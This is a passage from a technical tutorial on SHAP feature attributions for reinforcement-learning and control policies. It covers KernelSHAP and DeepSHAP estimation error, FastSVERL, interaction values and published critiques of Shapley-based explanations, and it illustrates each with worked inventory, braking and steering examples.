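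$$\tfrac12\phi_{\text{hand}}^2+\tfrac12(5-\phi_{\text{hand}})^2$$

The minimum is at 2.5, so each stock is credited with 2.5 units, the same as under the Shapley formula. The linear model fits badly, but its coefficients are still the exact SHAP values. When only one stock is known, the model predicts an order of 2.5 units, while the policy orders nothing.

#### Errors that more coalitions remove

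Suppose KernelSHAP draws ten coalitions, of which six contain only stock on hand and four only stock on order. It now minimises 6φ² + 4(5 − φ)², where φ is the value for stock on hand, and returns 2 for stock on hand and 3 for stock on order. The regression still forces these values to add up to 5, so a correct total doesn't show that the sample was large enough.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, suggest pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, which contains exactly the features the first one lacks. In the inventory example, pairing gives the exact answer because it guarantees equal numbers of the two coalitions. On four data sets about income, bank marketing, credit and breast cancer, KernelSHAP without pairing needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

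Covert and Lee also proved that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the exact values as the number of coalitions grows. They could not prove that the estimates are right on average for a fixed number, but when they explained one income prediction 250 times, nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than consistent bias. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many.

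Their stopping rule ends sampling once the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values. If the ratio is 4% after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 16,000 in total. Two features with nearly equal SHAP values can still be ranked in the wrong order at that point.

#### Errors that more coalitions leave

Drawing more coalitions doesn't add background states or change how KernelSHAP fills in unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP is only as correct as its characteristic function.

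The SHAP software can also add a regularisation penalty that pushes small coefficients towards zero, which can erase small but real contributions. Lundberg and Lee found that regularisation improved accuracy for a given number of model runs, but their proof that the regression recovers Shapley values assumes no penalty.

### DeepSHAP: passing credit back through the network

DeepSHAP uses the network's weights instead of sampling coalitions. It runs the network on the state being explained and on a reference state, records how much each unit's activation differs, and assigns the difference in output to the inputs by working back through the network. Lundberg and Lee based it on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that also compares activations with a reference.

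For a unit that turns an input *u* into an activation *g(u)*, DeepSHAP calculates a multiplier:

$$m=\frac{g(u)-g(u_0)}{u-u_0}$$

Here *u*₀ is the unit's input in the reference state. DeepSHAP multiplies these ratios and the connection weights along each path from a feature to the output, then adds the products from all paths, as the chain rule does for derivatives. The estimated SHAP value is this sum times the feature's difference from its reference value.

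The inventory policy is a network with one unit. Its input is *u* = 10 − stock on hand − stock on order, and its output is max(0, *u*). Between the reference (8, 8) and the state (2, 3), *u* rises from −6 to 5 and the order rises from 0 to 5. The multiplier is 5/11. Stock on hand accounts for 6 of the 11-unit rise in *u*, and stock on order for the other 5:

- stock on hand: 5/11 × 6 ≈ 2.7
- stock on order: 5/11 × 5 ≈ 2.3

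The exact values are 2.5 each. DeepSHAP gets them wrong because it replaces the unit's bent response with a straight line between the two points. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that DeepLIFT's rescale rule, which this calculation follows, first finds the exact SHAP value of the hidden unit and then divides it linearly among the inputs. With reference (5, 5), *u* is never negative for any coalition, so the straight line is correct and DeepSHAP returns the exact values of 3 and 2.

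DeepSHAP can also give different explanations of two networks that always choose the same action. A second network could calculate max(0, 10 − stock on hand), subtract the stock on order, and replace any negative result with zero. It orders the same quantity as the first network for all possible stock levels. With reference (20, 20), the attributions for state (2, 3) are:

| Calculation | Stock on hand | Stock on order |
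|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP values, either network | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSHAP, first network | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSHAP, second network | 1.6 | 3.4 |

An engineer who compares two trained policies with DeepSHAP might therefore mistake a difference in network structure for a difference in behaviour.

The original DeepSHAP used the average background state as its reference. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues that this is wrong for non-linear models and recommends a distribution of references instead. With background states (0, 0) and (10, 10), averaging DeepSHAP's two explanations gives +0.33 and −0.33, close to the exact +0.25 and −0.25. Using the average state, (5, 5), as the only reference gives +3 and +2. A larger background does not remove the error from the straight-line approximation, because each comparison already contains that error before the results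 are averaged.

### Explaining a tree fitted to the agent's behaviour

An analyst can also record an agent's behaviour, train decision trees to predict it, and compute SHAP values for the trees. The trees are easier to analyse than the network, and fast SHAP algorithms exist for them.

*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a toolkit that uses this approach to assess an agent's competence. One of the agents commanded troops in the strategy game StarCraft II. The toolkit calculated 13 measures at each step of 1,000 recorded episodes. Value, for example, is the critic's estimate rescaled to between −1 and 1. Confidence is 1 when the agent is certain to choose one action and −1 when all actions are equally likely.

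*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a separate ensemble of trees to predict each of the 13 measures from 529 descriptions of the battle, such as the types of units and the size of each force. It then averaged SHAP values over about 300,000 test cases to find which descriptions affected the predictions most.

These SHAP values explain the trees' predictions of the agent's value or confidence, and do not directly explain its actions. The policy network receives the map as three grids of 192 × 144 cells, not the 529 descriptions. A large SHAP value for the number of enemy units shows that this number helps the trees predict confidence, for example, but not that the network counts units.

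The same problem can occur when a tree predicts actions from the policy's own inputs. Suppose the inventory log contains (2, 6), where the policy ordered 2 units, and (4, 2), where it ordered 4. A tree can reproduce both orders with the rule "order 2 if fewer than 3 units are on hand, otherwise order 4". With marginal removal and these two states as the background, the SHAP values for (2, 6) are:

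| Model explained | Stock on hand | Stock on order |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | +1 | −2 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 |

The tree's attributions are exact for the tree, but they give the wrong sign for stock on hand and miss the effect of stock on order. An analyst who checks the tree only on the log, where it scores perfectly, would miss this fault, and should also compare the two models on the hybrid states that SHAP creates. In state (2, 2), for example, the policy orders 6 units and the tree orders 2.

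### FastSVERL: training networks to explain a policy

KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values from scratch for every state. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, NeurIPS 2025) presents FastSVERL, which trains a network that can estimate the SHAP values for any state in a single pass. FastSVERL can explain action probabilities, value estimates or returns, and it uses conditional removal.

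#### Learning the coalition values

The first network, called the characteristic model, estimates *v(C)*. It receives a state in which a value that never occurs, such as −1 for a stock level, replaces each unknown feature. For action probabilities, training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\beta)=\mathbb E_{s,a,C}\left|\pi(s,a)-\hat\pi(s,a\mid C;\beta)\right|^2$$

Here π is the policy and π̂ is the characteristic model, with weights β. The states come from those the policy visits, the actions from a uniform distribution, and the coalitions from a random draw.

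The error cannot reach zero, because different states look the same when features are hidden. In the earlier four-square example, squares 3 and 4 are both green, and the agent goes North from square 3 but not from square 4. If the network's only input is the colour green, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a 0.5 probability of going North, which is the conditional average that SHAP requires. The same method works for value estimates, with the critic's output in place of π.

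For returns, the agent must act on partial information in the explained state *s*ₑ and follow its normal policy elsewhere. Solving this separately for every state and coalition would be impractical, so FastSVERL trains one value network, *V*, for all of them. It minimises

$$\mathbb E\left|r+\gamma V'(s'\mid s_e,C)-V(s\mid s_e,C)\right|^2$$

This compares the network's estimate for a state with the reward *r* plus the discounted estimate for the next state *s′*. Here γ is the discount factor, and *V′* is a copy of the network updated only periodically. A variant learns action values instead, which lets it reuse transitions recorded under other policies.

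#### Learning the SHAP values

A second network, the Shapley model, learns to predict the SHAP values themselves. For action probabilities, its loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s,a,C}\Bigl|v_{s,a}(C)-v_{s,a}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Bigr|^2$$

This is KernelSHAP's regression applied to many states at once, with coalitions drawn in proportion to the same weights. The network's predictions aren't guaranteed to add up to the true change, so FastSVERL then divides any shortfall or excess equally among the features. If the network predicted 0.6 for the square's number and 0.1 for its colour when explaining North, the total would be 0.05 short of the true 0.75. Adding 0.025 to each gives 0.625 and 0.125, the exact values in that example.

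Beechey and Şimşek prove that this training recovers the exact SHAP values if the coalition values are exact, the optimisation is perfect and the network is flexible enough. They do not prove the same for the network that estimates returns under partial information, because deep reinforcement learning generally lacks convergence guarantees.

They also removed the need for the characteristic model when explaining action probabilities and value estimates. At each training step, they draw one recorded state that matches the known features and use the policy's output there in place of *v(C)*. For a green square, the target for North is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, averaging 0.5. In the two-letter Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact coalition values.

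#### Accuracy and scale

The Mastermind game was small enough for Beechey and Şimşek to compare FastSVERL's estimates with exact values. When they explained returns, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each of the three trained models. Returns in this game range from −2 to 1, so the typical error was less than 0.1 on a 3-point range. Training with estimated coalition values produced less accurate SHAP values than training with exact ones.

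They also used a grid with a variable number of dimensions to separate the effects of states and features. The training needed to reach a fixed loss grew roughly polynomially with the number of states, but changed little with the number of features when the number of states was held constant. In practice, the number of states usually grows with the number of features. A grid with 10 positions per dimension has 1,000 states for three features and 10,000 for four.

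Three larger versions of Mastermind tested whether training remained manageable. These figures are for action probabilities, averaged over 10 runs:

| Guesses allowed | Features | Minimum number of states | Coalitions per state | Updates for the characteristic model | Updates for the Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 43 million | 17 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
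| 6 | 36 | 280 billion | 69 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

Training took about the same number of updates in all three versions, even though the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold. Exact values are infeasible to compute for these games, so the results show that training converges but not that the attributions are correct. The Shapley model can achieve a low loss while reproducing the characteristic model's errors.

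For the largest game, Beechey and Şimşek show one position after four guesses. The second, third and fourth guesses had the most influence on the next guess, while the redundant first guess and the two unused rows had little or none. This pattern is plausible because it fits a sensible strategy. They regard the zeros for the unused rows as a sign that the approximation respects the nullity axiom. Under conditional removal, however, the exact value for the fifth row need not be zero, because seeing that the row is empty reveals that the agent has made at most four guesses, which can help predict its next one.

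#### Old data and a changing policy

When FastSVERL was trained on a replay buffer in a gridworld with seven states, using the raw action-probability weights described earlier made the estimates worse than using no weights. Dividing the weights in each batch by their sum solved this and gave the best results among the methods that used old data. Limiting the weights to a range around 1 reduced accuracy, and tighter limits reduced it more.

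FastSVERL can also learn alongside an agent that is still training. In the small Mastermind game, Beechey and Şimşek made 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates to the explanation networks for every update to the agent. With 1 or 2 updates, the error in the SHAP values for value estimates rose sharply when the agent's play improved quickly, because the explanations still described its earlier behaviour. With 10 or 50, it stayed relatively low. The ratio made little difference to the explanations of action probabilities in the gridworld, where errors were already small.

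#### Limits

The experiments used only discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to adapt easily to continuous actions but consider continuous states harder. A replay buffer covers such states only sparsely, and it may contain no other state with the same joint angle as the one being explained. They suggest learning a model of the state distribution. That would add another source of error to the explanations engineers most want, those of robots and vehicles.

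The FastSVERL paper also calls for user studies and trials in real systems. Its experiments illustrate how FastSVERL behaves but do not compare it with KernelSHAP or other estimators. Two million training updates are hard to justify for explaining a few decisions, but they might be worthwhile for explaining every step of a long deployment.

### Estimation error and errors in the question

Estimation error is the difference between the reported attributions and the exact SHAP values for the chosen policy, output, removal rule and background. Repeating KernelSHAP with new random coalitions reveals most of this error, but repeating DeepSHAP with the same background reveals none of it because the method returns the same numbers. Retraining a tree or FastSVERL shows how much the results vary, but not whether they all have the same error. For any of these methods, an engineer can compare the estimates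 for a few states with exact values or, if there are too many features to compute those, with a very long KernelSHAP run that uses the same removal rule.

This comparison cannot show whether the analyst chose the right removal method. In the earlier example, stock on hand gets +1.5 with marginal removal and 0 with conditional removal. A KernelSHAP estimate of +1.4 has an error of only 0.1 relative to the marginal value. Sampling more coalitions will bring the estimate closer to +1.5, even if the analyst needs the conditional value of 0.

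## What one number per feature hides when features interact

Suppose two shops each order 10 units on a day when stock is low and the demand forecast is high. The first shop orders 10 units if both conditions hold and nothing otherwise (rule A). The second orders 5 units for low stock and another 5 for a high forecast (rule B). On the reference day, stock is ample and the forecast is ordinary, so neither shop orders anything.

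| Known features | Order under rule A | Order under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| low stock | 0 | 5 |
| high forecast | 0 | 5 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

For low stock, the SHAP values are:

- rule A: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 5
- rule B: ½ × (5 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 5) = 5

The high forecast also gets 5 under both rules, so the two explanations are identical. But if a delivery fills the shelf while the forecast stays high, the order falls to 0 under rule A and to 5 under rule B. A manager who reads "low stock contributed 5 units" and expects the order to fall by 5 would be right under rule B, but under rule A it falls by 10.

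The rules differ in how the two features interact. To measure an interaction, subtract what each feature adds alone from what they add together:

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset)$$

This gives 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10 for rule A and 10 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 0 for rule B.

An interaction, like a SHAP value, depends on the reference state. When the base-stock policy orders 5 units in state (2, 3), the two features do not interact relative to (5, 5), because 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. Relative to (8, 8), changing either feature alone triggers no order, so the interaction is 5. The equal split of 2.5 and 2.5 in that comparison came entirely from the interaction.

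### SHAP interaction values

With more than two features, the interaction of a pair can depend on which other features are known. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018 for models made of decision trees, average it over all coalitions *C* of the other features:

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i,j\})-v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C\cup\{j\})+v(C)\bigr]$$

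The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between the two features. Whatever remains of a feature's SHAP value is its main effect:

$$\Phi_{ii}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\Phi_{ij}$$

The results for the two ordering rules are now different:

| Part of the order | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of low stock | 0 | 5 |
| Main effect of high forecast | 0 | 5 |
| Interaction, half credited to low stock | 5 | 0 |
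| Interaction, half credited to high forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

A reader has to add the two halves to recover the interaction of 10.

Exact interaction values require no extra runs of the policy, because they use the same coalition values as exact SHAP values. Estimating them from samples is harder because each term combines four coalition values instead of two, which doubles its variance if the errors are independent and equally large. The fast algorithm for decision trees does not work on a neural network.

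The number of results also grows quickly:

| Task | Features | Action dimensions | SHAP values per state | Main effects and pair interactions per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 16 | 72 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 33 | 198 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 102 | 918 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 216 | 3,024 |

An engineer could study 72 numbers for one decision of the lunar lander, but a 1,000-step episode of the four-legged Ant would produce about 3 million.

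Pair interactions can also be confusing when three features act together. Suppose rule C orders 10 units only if stock is low, the forecast is high and the supplier is open, and none of these holds in the reference state. Each condition has a SHAP value of 3.33. Low stock and a high forecast have an interaction of 0 if the supplier is closed and 10 if it is open, so their average interaction is 5. The other two pairs also average 5. The three interactions add up to 15, but the order is 10. To correct the total, SHAP gives each condition a main effect of −1.67, even though none of them ever lowers the order.

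Another definition, the Shapley–Taylor index, avoids the negative numbers here. It sets each main effect to what the feature adds alone, which is 0, and gives each pair 3.33. Analysts who report interactions therefore have to name the index as well as the removal rule and the background. Neither index shows directly that all three conditions are necessary, because that requires a separate term for the triple. Ant has 2,925 triples for each motor.

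The methods in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* and *ReShap* both report one value per feature. *ReShap* collects these values into a vector for each state and uses it to explain simpler substitutes for the policy. In the state explained here, rules A and B both give the vector (5, 5), so the vector cannot show which rule a policy follows. For Atari games, *ReShap* first compresses the images into 16 features. These would have 120 pairwise interactions for every output explained.

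### Why policies are prone to interactions

Many controllers contain a threshold, such as the max(0, …) in the base-stock policy. Below the threshold, a change in one feature may have no effect unless another feature changes too. Policies with discrete actions have thresholds wherever the preferred action changes.

Limits on the action have the opposite effect. Suppose the supplier's van holds only 6 units. In state (0, 1), the base-stock policy would order 9 units without this limit, but now it orders 6. Starting from (5, 5), changing only stock on hand would give an order of 5, and changing only stock on order would give an order of 4, so the interaction is 6 − 5 − 4 + 0 = −3. The SHAP values are 3.5 for stock on hand and 2.5 for stock on order, but if stock on order returned to 5, the order would fall by only 1 unit. SHAP values overstate the effect of undoing one change here, whereas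 under rule A they understated it. Explaining the order before the limit applies removes this interaction and gives SHAP values of 5 and 4, but it no longer explains the quantity the shop orders.

Safety overrides can make a feature temporarily irrelevant. Suppose a car brakes at full force (1) if there is an obstacle ahead. Without an obstacle, it brakes at 0.6 if it is going too fast and otherwise not at all. It is now going too fast and there is an obstacle ahead:

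| Known features | Braking force |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| excessive speed | 0.6 |
| obstacle | 1 |
| both | 1 |

The SHAP values are 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for the obstacle, even though the car would brake just as hard at a lower speed. If a separate program applies the override after the policy network has chosen a command, SHAP values for the network will not reflect the override. To include it, the engineer has to compute SHAP values for the command that reaches the brakes.

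Some features matter only in one operating mode. A walking robot's policy may use the ankle angle only while the foot is on the ground, and a shop's policy may use the sales forecast only during a promotion. The mode then interacts with every feature whose effect it turns on or off.

Redundant features also interact, because one can replace another. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid features from simulated robots, hiding several together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone did little harm. They tentatively suggest that interactions may explain why SHAP importance did not predict which features the one-legged Hopper could do without. The experiments measured effects on the return, but not interactions in the actions.

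### Effects that cancel

A feature can have a SHAP value of zero even though the action depends on it. Suppose a car is pointing too far to the left. If it is driving forwards, the policy steers 10° to the right (+10) to straighten it. If it is reversing, the policy steers 10° to the left (−10) to make the same correction. The state being explained is the reversing car, and the reference state is a car driving straight ahead.

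| Known features | Steering angle |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| reverse gear | 0 |
| pointing left | +10 |
| both | −10 |

The SHAP values are:

- pointing left: ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (−10 − 0) = 0
- reverse gear: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (−10 − 10) = −10

The explanation attributes all the steering to the gear, but a car reversing in a straight line would not steer at all. The car's direction has an effect of +10 when it is added before the gear and −10 when it is added after, and these average to zero. Interaction values separate the direction's main effect of +10 from its interaction with the gear, which is −20.

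This cancellation occurs within a single comparison, unlike in Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, where positive and negative SHAP values cancelled across reference states. Averaging absolute SHAP values over many decisions does not reveal the cancellation. If the steering angle is proportional to the car's heading error, the heading has a SHAP value of zero in every reversing manoeuvre, so its mean absolute value is zero too.

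A feature's positive and negative SHAP values can also cancel when they are averaged across decisions. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional removal, a feature's average contribution to the probability of an action is zero over the states that the policy visits. Averaging absolute values instead prevents this, but it cannot recover effects that cancelled within a single SHAP value.

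### Products and equal shares

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values make sense for additive models but are hard to interpret for others. Their main example is a product:

$$f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

Suppose a model's output *f(x)* is the product of *d* independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected product is zero, so only the full coalition has a non-zero value. SHAP therefore gives every feature an equal share, *f(x)/d*. With two features, if *x*₁ is 0.1 and *x*₂ is 100, their product is 10 and each feature gets 5.

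SHAP's equal shares are a poor guide to the effects of small changes. Adding 0.1 to *x*₁ doubles the output from 10 to 20, while adding 0.1 to *x*₂ raises it only to 10.01. The equal shares could still be defended as fair, because setting either feature to zero would make the product zero.

Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the additivity axiom, which is part of the linearity axiom described earlier. Without it, Shapley values would not be the only solution; another could give zero to features that have no effect and divide the total equally among the rest. This equal split would be of little use for a linear model because it would hide which inputs matter most. Kumar and colleagues consider Shapley values just as uninformative for non-additive models when people use them to find which input changes would affect the output most.

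In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) reply that most earlier criticisms, including this paper's, concern the results of existing tools and not necessarily the theory. Their reply does not answer the product example, which uses exact values and independent features.

The example applies to continuous control, since the steering rule is a product if forward gear is +1, reverse gear is −1 and the heading error is positive to the left. If both gears are equally common in the background and heading errors average zero in each, the gear and the heading each get −5 for the steering angle of −10. With the single reference used earlier, the gear got −10 and the heading got 0. Real rollouts will rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the shares will seldom be equal, but features can interact even when the policy is not an exact product.

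Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over every coalition, because people find some comparisons more meaningful than others. They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives at the wrong temperature, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. These values rank temperature first, but a reader might take the 1/6 to mean that losing one mutation would have a small effect, when it would have none. Similarly, if a moving car's camera and radar can each trigger the brakes, an engineer could misjudge how much the car depends on either sensor.

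Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares SHAP values with logical explanations. A logical explanation is a set of features that, if held at their current values, guarantee the same output whatever values the other features take. No smaller part of the set can guarantee this. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

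One of their examples can be read as a pump controller with two modes. In mode 1 the pump is on if sensor A reads 1, and in mode 0 it is on if sensor B reads 1. The controller is now in mode 1, A reads 0 and B reads 1, so the pump is off. The mode and sensor A together guarantee this, and sensor B is irrelevant. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, the pump is on half the time, and the exact SHAP values are:

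- mode: −0.25
- sensor A: −0.375
- sensor B: +0.125

Sensor B gets a non-zero value because it would matter in mode 0, which some coalitions include. Its value is still the smallest here, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of true-or-false inputs.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a more extreme example with numerical outputs. One version of it is:

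| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The state to explain is (1, 1), and all four states are equally likely, so the average output is 0. Feature 1 alone guarantees an output of 1. Learning its value first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, but learning it second lowers the expected output from 2 to 1, so its SHAP value is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Feature 2 is irrelevant in this state, since changing it would leave the output at 1. But learning its value first raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and learning it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

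The first of these papers assumed Boolean features and classifiers, so it left open whether the problem could affect a robot's motor commands. Létoffé and colleagues extended the result to functions with continuous inputs and outputs. Some of their examples are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. Others can be differentiated any number of times. A smooth control policy can therefore have the same fault. The proofs assume that features are independent and uniformly distributed, which is rarely true of rollouts. They also establish only that such functions exist, not how often training produces them.

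Defenders of SHAP can reply that a SHAP value helps explain why the output differs from its average, whereas relevance depends on what would keep the output as it is. In the four-state example, learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 2, so it is reasonable to give feature 2 some credit. The nullity axiom also holds, because feature 2 changes the output when feature 1 is 0.

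This reply justifies the calculation but not the way many people read the result. An engineer may take a value of zero to mean that the current action does not depend on a feature, but the four-state example shows that this can be false. In the braking example, the engineer could also take the value of 0.3 for speed as evidence that slowing down would have reduced the braking.

#### Changing the characteristic function

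*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* reached a narrower conclusion. It kept the Shapley formula and blamed the characteristic function, which averages the model's outputs. One of its replacements is

$$v_a(C)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the features in } C \text{ guarantee an output within } \delta \text{ of } f(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

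The analyst chooses the tolerance δ. A feature then scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the four-state example, with a small tolerance, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the braking example, the obstacle scores 1 and speed scores 0. The method also works for discrete actions without assigning them numerical values, because it depends only on whether the action stays the same.

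For a continuous policy, the scores can depend heavily on the tolerance δ. In state (9, 3) the base-stock policy orders nothing. If each stock can range from 0 to 20, having 9 units on hand guarantees an order of at most 1. With a tolerance of 1 unit, stock on hand therefore gets a score of 1 and stock on order gets 0. With no tolerance, both features are needed to guarantee an order of 0, so each gets ½. A neural network may respond at least slightly to every input, and then every feature is relevant unless the analyst allows some tolerance.

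The new scores also leave out information that ordinary SHAP values contain. They are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the action, and they add up to 1 instead of the number of units ordered. They do not distinguish rule A from rule B either. With a small tolerance, both conditions are necessary to guarantee an order of 10 under either rule, so each gets ½.

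These scores can be harder to compute than ordinary SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for some logic circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. To compute them for a neural-network policy, an analyst would have to prove guarantees over whole regions of the state space.

They also propose an alternative that needs less computation and replaces the guarantee with the probability that the output stays within the tolerance. It runs on the existing SHAP software with almost no extra computation. On six small decision trees, the standard tool scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the new version never did. The alternative does not guarantee this result in general, and these trees have far fewer possible inputs than a robot controller.

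Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, point out that scores based on guarantees ignore what other sets of features contribute. Their two new scores measure how well each feature rules out adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still recommend correcting the characteristic function.

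### What attributions cannot reveal about local behaviour

Engineers often want to know what a policy would do if one input changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP can be no better than random guessing for such questions. Their result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, as SHAP is by its efficiency and linearity axioms. It assumes that the model could be any function in a moderately rich class, a condition that they say neural networks easily satisfy.

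Functions of a single feature illustrate the problem. Suppose *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the state to explain is *x* = 1. With only one feature, efficiency forces its SHAP value to equal the output minus the average output:

| Function | Output at *x* = 1 | Average output | SHAP value | Output at *x* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 + 2*x* − *x*² | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.99 |
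| 2 + 2*x* − 2*x*² | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.78 |

All three functions have the same SHAP value, but a small increase in *x* raises the first output and lowers the other two. Kumar and colleagues use the second function to warn against raising an input just because its SHAP value is positive. If *x* were the lean of a pole and the output a motor command, the SHAP value would not show whether the policy pushes harder or more gently as the pole leans further.

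The table uses continuous inputs and outputs, so this concern applies directly to continuous control. The theorem shows that SHAP *can* fail for models in a broad class, not that it fails for every policy. If an engineer knows that a policy is linear between the reference and the current state, SHAP values reveal its local behaviour. For the base-stock policy in state (2, 3) with reference (5, 5), stock on hand has a SHAP value of 3 and differs from its reference by −3. Dividing the SHAP value by this difference gives −1, the correct change in the order for each extra unit on hand. But the engineer cannot determine from the SHAP values alone whether the policy is linear.

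Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To check whether a motor command rises with a joint angle, an engineer can increase the angle slightly and run the policy again. To tell rule A from rule B, the engineer need only remove one condition and see whether the order falls to 0 or to 5.

The same approach can find interactions near the current state. An engineer replaces each feature, and then each pair of features, with values from a reference state. For Ant this takes 1 + 27 + 351 = 379 runs per reference, compared with 134 million for exact SHAP values, and each run returns the commands for all eight motors. The replaced values may still form an impossible state. The check can also miss interactions among three or more features. If any one of three redundant sensors is enough to trigger the brakes, the engineer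 has to replace all three to see that the car depends on them, because replacing one or two changes nothing.

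## Reading attributions in control and inventory: summaries, plots and case studies

A 1,000-step episode of the four-legged Ant robot produces 216,000 SHAP values, one for each pairing of its 27 inputs and eight motors at every step. Engineers have to condense these into rankings and charts to make them readable. Every summary leaves something out, so a reader can reach a false conclusion even when the SHAP values are exact.

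### From single decisions to a ranking

Global importance is the usual way to rank features for a whole policy. If the policy has one action dimension, the global importance of feature *i* is the average size of its SHAP value over *T* states:

$$I_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\phi_i(s_t)\right|$$

Take the inventory policy on three quiet-season mornings. With marginal removal and the same three mornings as the background, the SHAP values are:

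| State | Units ordered | Stock on hand | Stock on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 2 | −1.67 | +1.67 |
| (4, 4) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 6) | 2 | +1.67 | −1.67 |
| Mean SHAP value | | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Absolute values avoid the cancellation in the plain means, but they drop the sign. A bar chart of global importance would have two bars of 1.11 units and would not show a manager that the policy orders more when the shelf is low.

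Global importance also depends on how much each feature varied in the recorded states. Suppose a log contains only three mornings, all with 4 units on order: (2, 4), (4, 4) and (6, 4). With these mornings as the background, stock on hand has SHAP values of +2, 0 and −2, so its global importance is 1.33. Stock on order has a global importance of zero because replacing 4 with 4 changes nothing, even though the policy would order one unit less for every extra unit on order.

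Averaging over a whole episode can also hide a feature that matters only in emergencies. If an obstacle sensor contributes 1 to the braking force in one step out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise, its global importance is 0.001, far below that of a feature that contributes 0.05 at every step. An engineer who cares about emergencies should rank features separately for those steps.

A policy with several action dimensions has one ranking for each. To combine them, Engelhardt and colleagues divide the SHAP values for each action dimension by that action's standard deviation and then average over the *m* dimensions:

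$$I_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\sigma_k}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\phi_{i,k}(s_t)\right|$$

Here $\phi_{i,k}$ is the SHAP value of feature *i* for action dimension *k*, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that action. Suppose a car's steering has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and its acceleration has one of 0.5 m/s²:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value, steering | Mean absolute SHAP value, acceleration | Simple sum | Standardised average |
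|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading error | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Gap to the car ahead | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.45 |

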